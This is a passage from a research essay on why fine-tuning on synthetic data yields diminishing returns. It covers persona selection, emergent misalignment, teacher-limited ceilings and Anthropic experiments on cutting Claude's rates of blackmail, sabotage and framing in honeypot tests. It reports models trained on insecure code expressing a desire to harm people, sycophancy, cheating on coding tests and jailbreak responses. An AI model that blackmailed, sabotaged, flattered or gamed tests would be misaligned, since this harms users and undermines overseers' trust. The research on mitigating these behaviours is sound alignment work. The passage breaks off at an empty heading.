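The toy example illustrates selection but doesn't describe gradient descent exactly. A neural network has no list of manners and their odds, and the size of each update depends on the learning rate, the order of the examples and the number of passes. The Bayesian account has more direct support for examples in a prompt than for fine-tuning. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) reviews evidence that trained transformers maintain and update something like a probability distribution over the processes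 that could have generated the text they are given. For SFT, a similar flattening follows from the loss.

The model gives every possible next token $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss on the target token $y$ and its gradient are then

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1.$$

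For "Dodoma" in the first section's example, training reduced the size of this gradient from 0.95 to 0.40. At a probability of 0.99, it would be 0.01. The gradients on all the other tokens' scores add up to $1 - p_y$, so they shrink as well. Once the model gives the training tokens probabilities close to 1, more examples of the same kind barely change its weights.

In a slightly modified version of the toy example, gradient descent establishes the wanted manner quickly but removes the last failures very slowly. A single number, the logarithm of the odds, represents how strongly the model favours that manner. Each example raises this number by $(1 - p)\log 2$, so the first examples roughly double the odds, as before. The probability $p$ reaches 39% after 10 examples, 85% after 20 and 92% after 30, but it needs nearly 1,500 examples to reach 99.9%, compared with 20 under Bayes' rule. Going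 from 100 examples to 200 raises it only from 98.3% to 99.2%, a difference that a typical win-rate test would not detect.

Many real tokens never get close to probability 1 because the teacher had more than one plausible choice, such as starting a response with "Sure" or "Of course". For these tokens, the model's probabilities settle near the teacher's frequencies. Individual examples still produce gradients, but the gradients cancel out on average. In both cases the loss flattens because the model has matched the data.

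### Fine-tuning as selecting a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that the "manner" left undefined in the toy example is a character. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting text requires it. Post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character, even on subjects the example doesn't cover.

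Their best evidence comes from training that had surprisingly broad effects. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. When researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broad effect disappeared. Supplying bad code on request is much weaker evidence of a malicious character than inserting it unasked. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

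If fine-tuning selects personas, they should exist before it starts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of OLMo-3 7B that correspond to traits such as evil or rudeness and produce those traits when added to the activations. They found such directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions still worked on the fully post-trained model. SFT weakened the effect of only the rudeness direction, while the evil and sycophancy directions did not weaken until the DPO stage. In this model, then, SFT made it harder to induce a rude tone but not the harmful traits. These results come from artificially changing the activations, and the model may behave differently without that intervention.

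In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader argued that the persona account would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed benign after training on such code could also have counted as a success for the account. A defender replied that the training responses inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which is unusual even among careless programmers. The critic still disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The critic also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which would be better evidence than explanations of known results.

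Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to that standard in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far a model's activations under each of 15 system prompts were from its activations with no system prompt, which they took to represent its default persona. They then trained a separate model to show each of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under each prompt. With two base models, this made 120 fine-tuned models. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

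They also changed the distance experimentally. First they used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt. Then they trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt. Sycophancy ended up less than 6 points more common under that prompt than under others, compared with 26 points without the first step. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because changing the distance changed how widely the later training spread.

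### Training also changes the repertoire

Marks and colleagues discuss a stricter version of their account, in which fine-tuning only changes the odds of hypotheses already present in the base model. They consider it somewhat too strong. For example, small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appear to have learned the skill from scratch, which reweighting existing hypotheses can't explain.

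A second difficulty is that fine-tuning may also affect the personas it did not select. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became 75% less consistent on average across four model families. None showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so a broad loss of ability is an unlikely cause.

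Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48% and reduced consistency by 60% on average. Even this harmless fine-tuning altered the model's other characters, which should have stayed intact if training only selected one from a fixed repertoire. Costa and Vicente think this deterioration can happen alongside selection. The persona account still explains why the effects of training spread in particular directions, but it doesn't explain every change in the weights.

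### Fast learning and unfamiliar situations

A model can learn a manner quickly and still not show it in situations unlike its training data. In the toy example, the wanted manner became more likely because the alternatives predicted the training responses less well. An alternative that predicts them equally well stays just as likely relative to the wanted manner, no matter how many examples follow. "Refuse requests that would cause harm" and "refuse requests that contain alarming words" could give the same result on every training example but differ on a politely worded request for a poison. Two motives that lead to the same demonstrations are just as hard to tell apart.

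In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit in 1% of situations lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. The training loss and a test drawn from the same prompts can therefore look flat while the model still handles those rare situations badly.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on requests unlike its training examples, such as writing stand-up comedy. Of 20 responses, 20% failed and 45% were excellent, compared with 12% and 50% in their main sample of 50. These results are encouraging, but with only 20 responses, the true failure rate could easily be half or twice what they measured. The prompts also tested only new kinds of task and gave the model no incentive to misbehave.

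The format of the input can matter as much as its subject. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, it continued with file metadata, much as a base model might. But trained behaviour can also persist despite contrary instructions. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, then added a system prompt instructing it to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of them, whereas the original model accepted none.

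In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a trait spreads between subjects. They fine-tuned five models on responses that were unsafe or sycophantic in one subject, such as medicine, and then tested them on other subjects. They converted the percentage of responses showing the trait in each subject into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. On that scale, the relationship between the rates in one subject and another was nearly a straight line, and the line was largely the same across models. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line without changing the slope.

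Sycophancy spread almost completely, with slopes near 1, while unsafe advice often spread less. When unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine, the slope was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of the models and only 0.16 for OLMo-3. Mukherjee and colleagues studied undesirable traits, so good conduct may spread differently. If good conduct followed a line with a slope of 0.4, raising its rate from 50% to 98% in the training subject would raise it from 20% to only about 49% in another. A developer who tested only the training subject would see that the gains had almost levelled off, while the model still misbehaved about half the time in the other subject.

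## How the generating model limits what more data can teach

A model that has matched its training data can only be as well behaved as that data, with a few exceptions. Synthetic data consists of the generating model's responses, which the developer shapes through instructions, rewriting and filtering. Training on more examples from the same source makes the student model imitate those responses more closely, including their faults.

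### What unlimited data would produce

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generating model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that the filter keeps it. The surviving responses follow the distribution

$$q_F(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\,a(x,y')}.$$

The student's expected loss on this prompt is $-\sum_y q_F \log p$, where $p$ is its own distribution of responses. Adding and subtracting $\log q_F$ inside the sum splits the loss into two parts:

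$$-\sum_y q_F \log p \;=\; -\sum_y q_F \log q_F \;+\; \sum_y q_F \log \frac{q_F}{p} \;=\; H(q_F) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_F \,\|\, p).$$

This is the identity from the first section with the filter included. With unlimited examples, a flexible enough student and successful optimisation, SFT therefore drives the divergence to zero, and the student copies the generating model's filtered behaviour, including any faults the filter let through. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) accordingly classes this kind of training as distillation. Each example shows the student one response rather than the generating model's probabilities, but the frequencies of responses over many examples approximate those probabilities.

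Collecting more examples doesn't change the rate of flattery that the student approaches, which depends on the generating model and the filter. Suppose the generating model flatters the user in 20% of its drafts, and the filter removes three quarters of these while keeping everything else. Of every 100 drafts, 80 good ones and 5 flattering ones remain, so the student's rate of flattery approaches 5/85, or 5.9%. If the filter is instead a judge biased toward flattery, which keeps every flattering draft and rejects a tenth of the others, the rate approaches 20/92, or 21.7%, which is higher than the 20% expected with no filter.

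The limit depends on the whole procedure, so a student can end up better behaved than its teacher normally is. The Anthropic pipeline in the first section relies on this, since temporary instructions and rewriting produce better responses than the teacher would give without them. Filtering also changes the mix of prompts, because it rejects the most drafts on the prompts the teacher handles worst. Unless the developer generates replacements, the student gets the fewest examples on those prompts.

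A student model that always gives its most probable answer can avoid its teacher's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. Suppose the student has learned to give each answer the same probability as the teacher does. If the teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and scatters its mistakes over many different answers, the student will be right every time. If the teacher makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the student will always be wrong. The derivation covers only prompts like those in the training data, and on others the student may do better or worse than its teacher.

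### A curve with a floor

As an invented example, suppose a student model trained on $n$ examples misbehaves at a rate of $0.15 + 0.6/\sqrt{n}$. The 0.15 represents faults in the filtered data, and $0.6/\sqrt{n}$ represents what the student has yet to learn from that data.

| Examples | Misbehaviour rate | Most that further data could remove (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.0% | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 1.9 |
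| 10,000 | 15.6% | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 15.2% | 0.2 |

Going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 lowers the rate by 0.4 percentage points. A developer would need about 120,000 test scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. With a better source that has a floor of 10% and the same second term, the rate would fall to 15% after 144 examples, which is lower than it could get with any amount of data from the original source.

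Gan and Liu (2025), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, derived a bound with the same shape. Let $D$ be the distribution of the target task, $D_M$ that of the generating model's output, and $D_{\mathrm{gen}}$ that of the finished dataset. With the constants for network depth and the spread of the loss collected into $K$, their bound is

$$\text{expected error} \le C\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(D, D_M) + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(D_M, D_{\mathrm{gen}})\right] + K\sqrt{\frac{-\Delta I + B_{\mathrm{syn}} + H(e_M) + \delta}{n}}.$$

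The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and $C$ is the largest possible loss. The bracketed part doesn't contain $n$, so more data can't reduce it. The rest falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The term $\Delta I$ under the square root is the information gain, meaning information in the responses that came from the generating model rather than the prompt. $B_{\mathrm{syn}}$ measures how much the trained weights retain about the prompts and the generating model, $H(e_M)$ is the entropy of the generating model's contribution, and $\delta$ covers inefficiencies in prompting and filtering. Gan and Liu conclude that synthetic data should be faithful to the task and diverse, since diversity increases the information gain. The formula doesn't determine how much diversity is best, because a model that contributes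 more information may raise both $\Delta I$ and $H(e_M)$, which have opposite effects.

The bound gives only limited support for a floor because it is an upper limit on the error, so the true error could be much smaller and could keep falling. The error is the gap between the loss on the real task and the loss on the synthetic training data, not a misbehaviour rate. The bound also measures the distance from the task to the dataset by way of the generating model's raw output, so a filter that moves the data away from that output and towards the task can raise the bound. Measuring the distance from $D$ to $D_{\mathrm{gen}}$ directly avoids this and gives a bound at least as tight.

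Gan and Liu used simulations to test the role of diversity, representing each kind of data as a cluster of points. Synthetic data helped more when the generating model included clusters missing from the original sample. It helped less when the original sample covered more of the task, or when the generating model added irrelevant clusters.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on instructions and responses written by GPT-4o, with 3, 10 or 20 human examples in GPT-4o's prompt. More examples gave slightly better data. With the normalisation of their scores undone, the best synthetic set raised the judge's ten-point rating by about 0.36 over the untrained model, compared with 0.67 for the human-written training set. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote the data, it produced strings of near-copies, such as requests to explain blockchain, artificial intelligence and climate change "in simple terms", and the result was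 too poor to use. None of these experiments varied $n$ to look for the floor.

### Redundant examples

Near-copies flatten a curve even when each one is good. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. If every pair among $n$ observations has correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

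To see why, suppose each response's score on some trait is the sum of a part common to all responses and an individual part, with total variance $\sigma^2$, of which the common part accounts for a share $\rho$. Averaging $n$ responses shrinks the variance from the individual parts but not from the common part, so the variance of the average is $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/n]$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ gives the formula. As $n$ grows, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$.

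| Examples | Effective number, $\rho = 0.001$ | Effective number, $\rho = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 100 |
| no limit | 1,000 | 100 |

Even if the correlation between examples is only 0.001, far too small to notice when comparing two responses, no number of examples can count as more than 1,000 independent ones.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated and that learning works like taking an average. Neither is quite true of SFT, where one unusual example can teach something that thousands of others lack. If the common part comes from the teacher's tendencies, the KL argument already covers it, so adding the two penalties would count it twice.

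In real datasets, responses to the same prompt are usually much more alike than responses to different prompts. If the correlation is 0.5 within a prompt and zero between prompts, ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts count as about 1,800 independent examples (10,000/5.5), while one response to each of 10,000 prompts counts as 10,000. New prompts should therefore add more information than extra responses to existing prompts.

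Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, tested this on graduate-level mathematics and physics. They fixed the questions and the teacher, then trained students on 1 to 32 correct responses per question. For mathematics, the last doubling had these effects on accuracy:

| Teacher | Student | 16 responses per question | 32 responses per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2-7B | 39.8% | 42.4% |
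| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 34.0% |

Both students did better with the stronger teacher and were still improving with it at 32 responses. With Qwen2.5-72B, their scores had nearly stopped rising by then, more than 12 points below the teacher's own 46.6% on the same test. A student can therefore stop improving well before it matches its teacher on new questions.

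Guo and colleagues explain the curve by treating the teacher's responses as a source of many separate features, such as ways of reasoning. If a feature appears in one response with probability $q$, the chance that it is still missing after $r$ responses is $(1-q)^r$. After 32 responses, a feature with a 10% chance per response is missing only 3% of the time, but one with a 0.1% chance is still missing 97% of the time. With many rare features, the formula for accuracy becomes

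$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A r^{-\alpha},$$

where $P_\infty$ is the ceiling for that set of questions and that teacher. Features that the teacher never shows stay missing however large $r$ becomes.

This formula, fitted to the results for up to 16 responses, predicted accuracy at 32 with an average error of 0.45 points. A straight line against the logarithm of $r$, which has no ceiling, had an error of 0.54 points. The difference is small, so the experiment shows diminishing returns more clearly than a fixed ceiling.

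Adding questions worked better than adding responses. With the total number of examples held equal, using all the available physics questions beat using a half or a quarter of them with more responses each. In mathematics, the advantage appeared only when the total was larger. Extra responses to the original questions did better than new questions the teacher invented from them once Guo and colleagues equalised the number of examples. Before that, the invented questions had seemed to help. Giving the teacher random personas, changing its sampling temperature and selecting the most dissimilar responses all changed the measured variety of the data, but none reliably improved the student.

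That last result doesn't hold for every way of varying the prompts. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to expand 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into training documents for Llama 3 8B. Paraphrasing the texts brought slow gains, and the researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens. But when they listed the people, things and ideas in each text and asked GPT-4 to explain how pairs and triples of them were related, accuracy on questions about the texts rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. At 455 million tokens, accuracy was still rising steadily with the logarithm of the token count. GPT-4 therefore produced a much more useful dataset from the same texts when the prompts made each document cover something different.

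The student also overtook GPT-4, which scored 51.3% without the books. This is consistent with the KL argument, because GPT-4 was given the text when it wrote the training documents, and it scored 86.1% with the text. When the weaker Llama 3.1 8B wrote the documents instead, accuracy rose at the same rate from a lower starting level. These documents taught facts, so the experiment shows how to avoid redundancy but not how much good conduct would improve.

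Another way to avoid redundancy is to generate data in rounds. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing new seed examples based on the student's current state improved small models more per example than generating all the data at the start. Simple selection rules worked better than elaborate scoring by a language model.

Some plateaus may end with more data if part of it is real. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which synthetic text leaves out rare knowledge entirely. A student trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data first learns the common material, then hardly improves until it has seen enough of the rare material in the real part. If a share $\pi$ of the data is real, the plateau ends at $1/\pi$ times the dataset size at which it began. With 10% real data, the dataset must grow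 tenfold, and without real data the plateau never ends. A developer who stopped adding mixed data during the plateau would miss the later gains.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) tested how the results of fine-tuning on ChatGPT output change with the amount of data and the size of the base model. The base models were GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, and the datasets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The ratings hardly changed as the dataset grew, but they rose with the size of the base model.

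The students had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before fine-tuning, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second ChatGPT response to the same prompt also used a list 83% of the time, so LLaMA had almost nothing left to copy in its use of lists. The share of its responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% within the first 20 million tokens.

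Their factual accuracy did not follow. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the broad ChatGPT data lowered scores, while a narrow set of about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of the test raised them:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow synthetic questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

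ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the mismatch between a conversational style and a test that expects short, exact answers. They also warn that training a model to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support may teach it to guess. Crowd workers often missed the resulting errors because the responses sounded confident.

The plateau in this experiment came mainly from the limits of the student models, since they all had the same teacher and the larger ones did better. A small base model can copy ChatGPT's list formatting long before it can match ChatGPT's knowledge, so in practice the KL divergence between student and teacher may stop falling well above zero. Still, the results are often used to argue that the teacher limits how good the student can get, and the researchers do describe such models as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model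 they copy.

Copying style helps more with alignment than with knowledge. The fine-tuned models wrote less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could replace expensive human examples if the base model was already strong.

Base models have improved greatly since then, and synthetic datasets have grown. OpenThoughts 3, mentioned in the first section, has about 67 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in the 2023 experiment. The choice of teacher can now make a large difference, at least on narrow tasks. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) used the same procedure with two different teachers to train a model to write machine-checkable proofs about software. With up to 100 attempts per problem, the student solved 39% of problems when trained on data from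 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% when trained on data from the smaller o4-mini.

But a strong teacher doesn't suit every student. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on responses from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, two models from other families, made it worse. Training on responses that the teacher and student wrote jointly gave results 3.5% better than using DeepSeek-R1's alone and 16.8% better than using GPT-OSS's alone. Qwen3-8B had already been through extensive post-training, so imitating an unfamiliar style may have disrupted skills it had learned. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) accounts for this by sending each prompt to the teacher whose response is likely to be both high-quality and easy for the student to learn.

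### Patterns that no single example shows

Filters usually check one response at a time, so they can miss a habit that is harmless in each response but far too common across the dataset. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind had this problem when training Gemini 3 Flash on chats in which Gemini 3.1 Pro displayed desirable traits. To teach "appropriate agency", they wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

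If every training prompt is vague, the data fits both "ask when the request is vague" and "always ask", as with the two refusal rules in the previous section. More generally, the researchers say that a model trained on too much data of the form "if X then Y" learns to always do Y. Clear requests with direct answers would have distinguished the two rules, and the researchers found that mixing in ordinary chat data helped with problems of this kind. Without it, for example, their models sometimes became worse at using software tools, because none of the synthetic chats included tool use.

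To find such patterns before training, the team built a procedure with three steps:

1. *Scan.* A language model reads batches of transcripts and lists the structures, phrases and behaviours that recur in each batch.
2. *Cluster.* The procedure merges similar items and keeps only those that appeared in more than one scan.
3. *Count.* A language model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern, using a loose and a strict definition.

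The researchers used the procedure to investigate why a model had got worse on a test in which it plays a therapist and another model plays a client with delusions. They found that too many training responses opened by validating the user's emotions, which seemed likely to lead the model to accept the delusions. They then removed these examples and retrained. In a separate run, they removed examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise.

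| Pattern removed from the data | Model's rate with all the data | Rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a direct verdict | 52% | 41% |
| Opening with emotional validation | 26% | 20% |

Filtering hardly changed the delusion scores. All three models trained on synthetic chats, filtered or not, did much better than a model trained without them. The explanation that had seemed likely was therefore probably wrong, or at least incomplete. Filtering also removed only about a fifth of each habit, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, such as the ordinary chat data, pretraining or examples that the filter missed. A model can thus pick up a habit from its teacher without any change in its safety score, and developers may not get rid of the habit by deleting the obvious examples.

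### Using several generating models

When several teachers contribute to a dataset, the student's target is a weighted average of their filtered distributions, so mixing teachers dilutes only the habits they don't share. Suppose four teachers contribute equally and each uses its own pet phrase in 40% of its responses. Each phrase then appears in only 10% of the data. But if all four flatter the user 20% of the time, the student's rate of flattery still approaches 20%.

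Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared data from one teacher, data from four teachers and human-written data, using the same collection of about 15,000 questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, both already trained as assistants. To measure how much the outputs had narrowed, they calculated their perplexity under the original 8B model, which is lower for more predictable text. The original model's own outputs had an average perplexity of 1.30. Training on data from one small teacher lowered this to 1.26, while data from four teachers raised it to 1.38 and human data raised it to 2.68. Using several teachers therefore widened the range of outputs, but far less than human data did.

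Even that comparison favours the mixture, because the single teacher was always a Llama model, from the student's own family, while the mixture added three other families. Some of the benefit may have come from using teachers from other families rather than from using several teachers.

Using several teachers also reduced the 8B model's bias towards its own writing when it judged summaries. On a scale where zero means no bias, the score was 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 with one teacher, 0.159 with four and −0.013 with human data. If a developer uses the fine-tuned model to filter the next dataset, this bias will lead it to keep responses that share its faults.

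The effects on safety were mixed. Schaffelder and Gatt sent the models harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and looked for responses that were both harmful and well written. Among four versions of the 8B model, the one trained on data from a single small teacher produced 36% of these responses, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. When the 70B model was trained on data from several teachers, larger teachers led to more dangerous responses. The researchers suspect that large models refuse in different ways, which gives the student conflicting signals. Another Llama model did all the scoring, with no human check, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

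A developer's gain from extra teachers depends on how different the teachers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that the 50 most similar responses came from about 8 different models on average. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, the number would be 1, and if the models were interchangeable, it would be about 22. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from the models answering the same request. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompts reliably increased variety. They leave open whether models are homogeneous in any stronger sense.

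Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for alignment than shared phrasing, because mixing teachers can't dilute them and a filter built on a similar model may miss them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with accurate models. Developers tend to choose accurate models as teachers, so those teachers are likely to share mistakes. As a rough estimate from the formula for effective sample size, if the teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four teachers count as 1.6 independent ones, and 25 count as 1.9.

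## How response quality and stated reasons change the result

A model may keep misbehaving even after training on a dataset in which every response shows correct conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found this with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests from the first section. They first trained it on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these, each giving an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. Sonnet 4 responded to the scenarios, and a language model judge discarded the transcripts in which it misbehaved. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering by scores from the preference model that Anthropic used in RL at the time worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was a poor judge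 of conduct in such situations.

They had far more success after changing how Sonnet 4 wrote its responses. They gave it a temporary system prompt, as described in the first section, telling it to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They again kept only transcripts with correct conduct. The responses now more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

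| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | 1% |
| "Difficult advice" (described below) | 3 million | 1% |

Dataset size doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%, because the two sets have almost the same number of tokens. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results.

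Data "quality" covers whether the action is correct, whether the response gives reasons for it, how varied the prompts are, and how well the responses fit the model being trained. A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another. Here the action was correct in both datasets, and the most obvious difference between the better dataset and the other was in the reasons.

The temporary prompt produced better plans as well as fuller explanations. In one transcript written without it, an assistant that oversees repairs to fishing vessels learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It dwells on the rival's poor safety record, then briefly rules out sabotage. In a transcript from another scenario, written with the prompt, the assistant reasons that altering performance data would falsify records. It also plans to document the situation openly and object to an unfair metric through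 proper channels.

### Why correct conduct alone taught so little

The identity from the previous section suggests one reason for the weak 15% result. Kutasov and colleagues sampled the filtered transcripts from the model they were about to train, so at the start the student's distribution $p$ was the same as the distribution $q$ that produced the responses. If the judge keeps a share $Z$ of the responses to a prompt, each response it keeps has probability $q/Z$ in the filtered data. The divergence that SFT can remove is then

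$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_F \,\|\, q) = \sum_y q_F \log_2 \frac{q/Z}{q} = -\log_2 Z.$$

If Sonnet 4 behaves well 78% of the time on the training prompts, as it did on the tests, this comes to 0.36 bits per response. The transcripts average about 3,000 tokens each, including prompts, so the model would have written almost all of the text it trains on anyway. On prompts where it always behaves well, it has nothing to learn. With unlimited data it would still learn never to misbehave on prompts like these, but the signal is weak, and 10,000 transcripts may be too few.

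Responses written under a temporary prompt come from a different distribution, so the student has more to learn once the prompt is removed. On this account, the ethical reasoning helped partly because Sonnet 4 would not normally have written it. Kutasov and colleagues emphasize the content of the reasoning more, and conclude that examples of good conduct work better when they include admirable reasons for it. The Claude experiments can't separate these explanations, because the responses with reasons were also the less familiar ones.

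### One point and a short curve

One data point, a rate of 15% after 10,000 transcripts, can't establish early saturation, even though it looks like it. Another 10,000 transcripts might have lowered the rate further or had no effect. The repeat with 8,000 doesn't settle this either, because going from 8,000 to 10,000 is only a third of a doubling.

The curve for responses with ethical reasoning is short, and it was still falling at its end. Misbehaviour dropped from 3% to 1% as the data grew from 29 million tokens to 85 million, about one and a half doublings, so it roughly halved with each doubling. In percentage points, the gain is only 1.3 per doubling, which most of the win-rate tests in earlier sections would have missed. A developer needs about 770 independent trials per model to have an 80% chance of telling 3% from 1%. A plot in percentage points can therefore look flat near zero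 while the misbehaviour rate is still falling severalfold.

When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's alignment post-training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour rate fell slightly and levelled off early. They attribute this to the training data, which was nearly all ordinary chat, whereas the tests let the model act through software tools. The run covered post-training in general, so it is only indirect evidence about SFT. If their diagnosis is right, more chats of the same kind would have done little to reduce misbehaviour further, much as more single-exchange examples would not have taught LIMA to handle long conversations.

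### Advice about someone else's dilemma

A test result is hard to interpret if the model was trained on near-copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The limit has been 10% since an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the wait for approval. Claude declines to name a new figure, saying the decision belongs to the operators, executives and perhaps regulators. It then suggests approving easily reversible measures in advance and asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of the earlier blackout.

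Kutasov and colleagues produced these conversations with the pipeline described in the first section. Just 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revises the prompts to be more realistic and less repetitive, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within measurement error of the full pipeline's 1%. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrites the responses to match the constitution, the rate was 19%. That rewriting step, one of four model calls per example, thus accounts for nearly all of the effect.

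The ablation also shows that unfamiliar prompts were not enough. Training on advice scenarios with a temporary prompt, but without the final rewrite, lowered Sonnet 4's rate only from 22% to 19%. Yet with the test-like scenarios, a temporary prompt had been enough to lower it to 3%. Perhaps responses need to be better when the scenarios are less like the test, but the experiments don't establish this.

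The ranking changed on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which none of the datasets imitated. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the result, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. The comparison included the 85-million-token set, whose responses contained ethical reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain why difficult advice did better. The change of situation probably mattered, and the rewriting against the constitution may have too.

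The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. More test-like data can keep lowering the honeypot score without changing the broader score, so a developer who watches only the honeypots may think the model is still improving.

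### Testing the reasons separately

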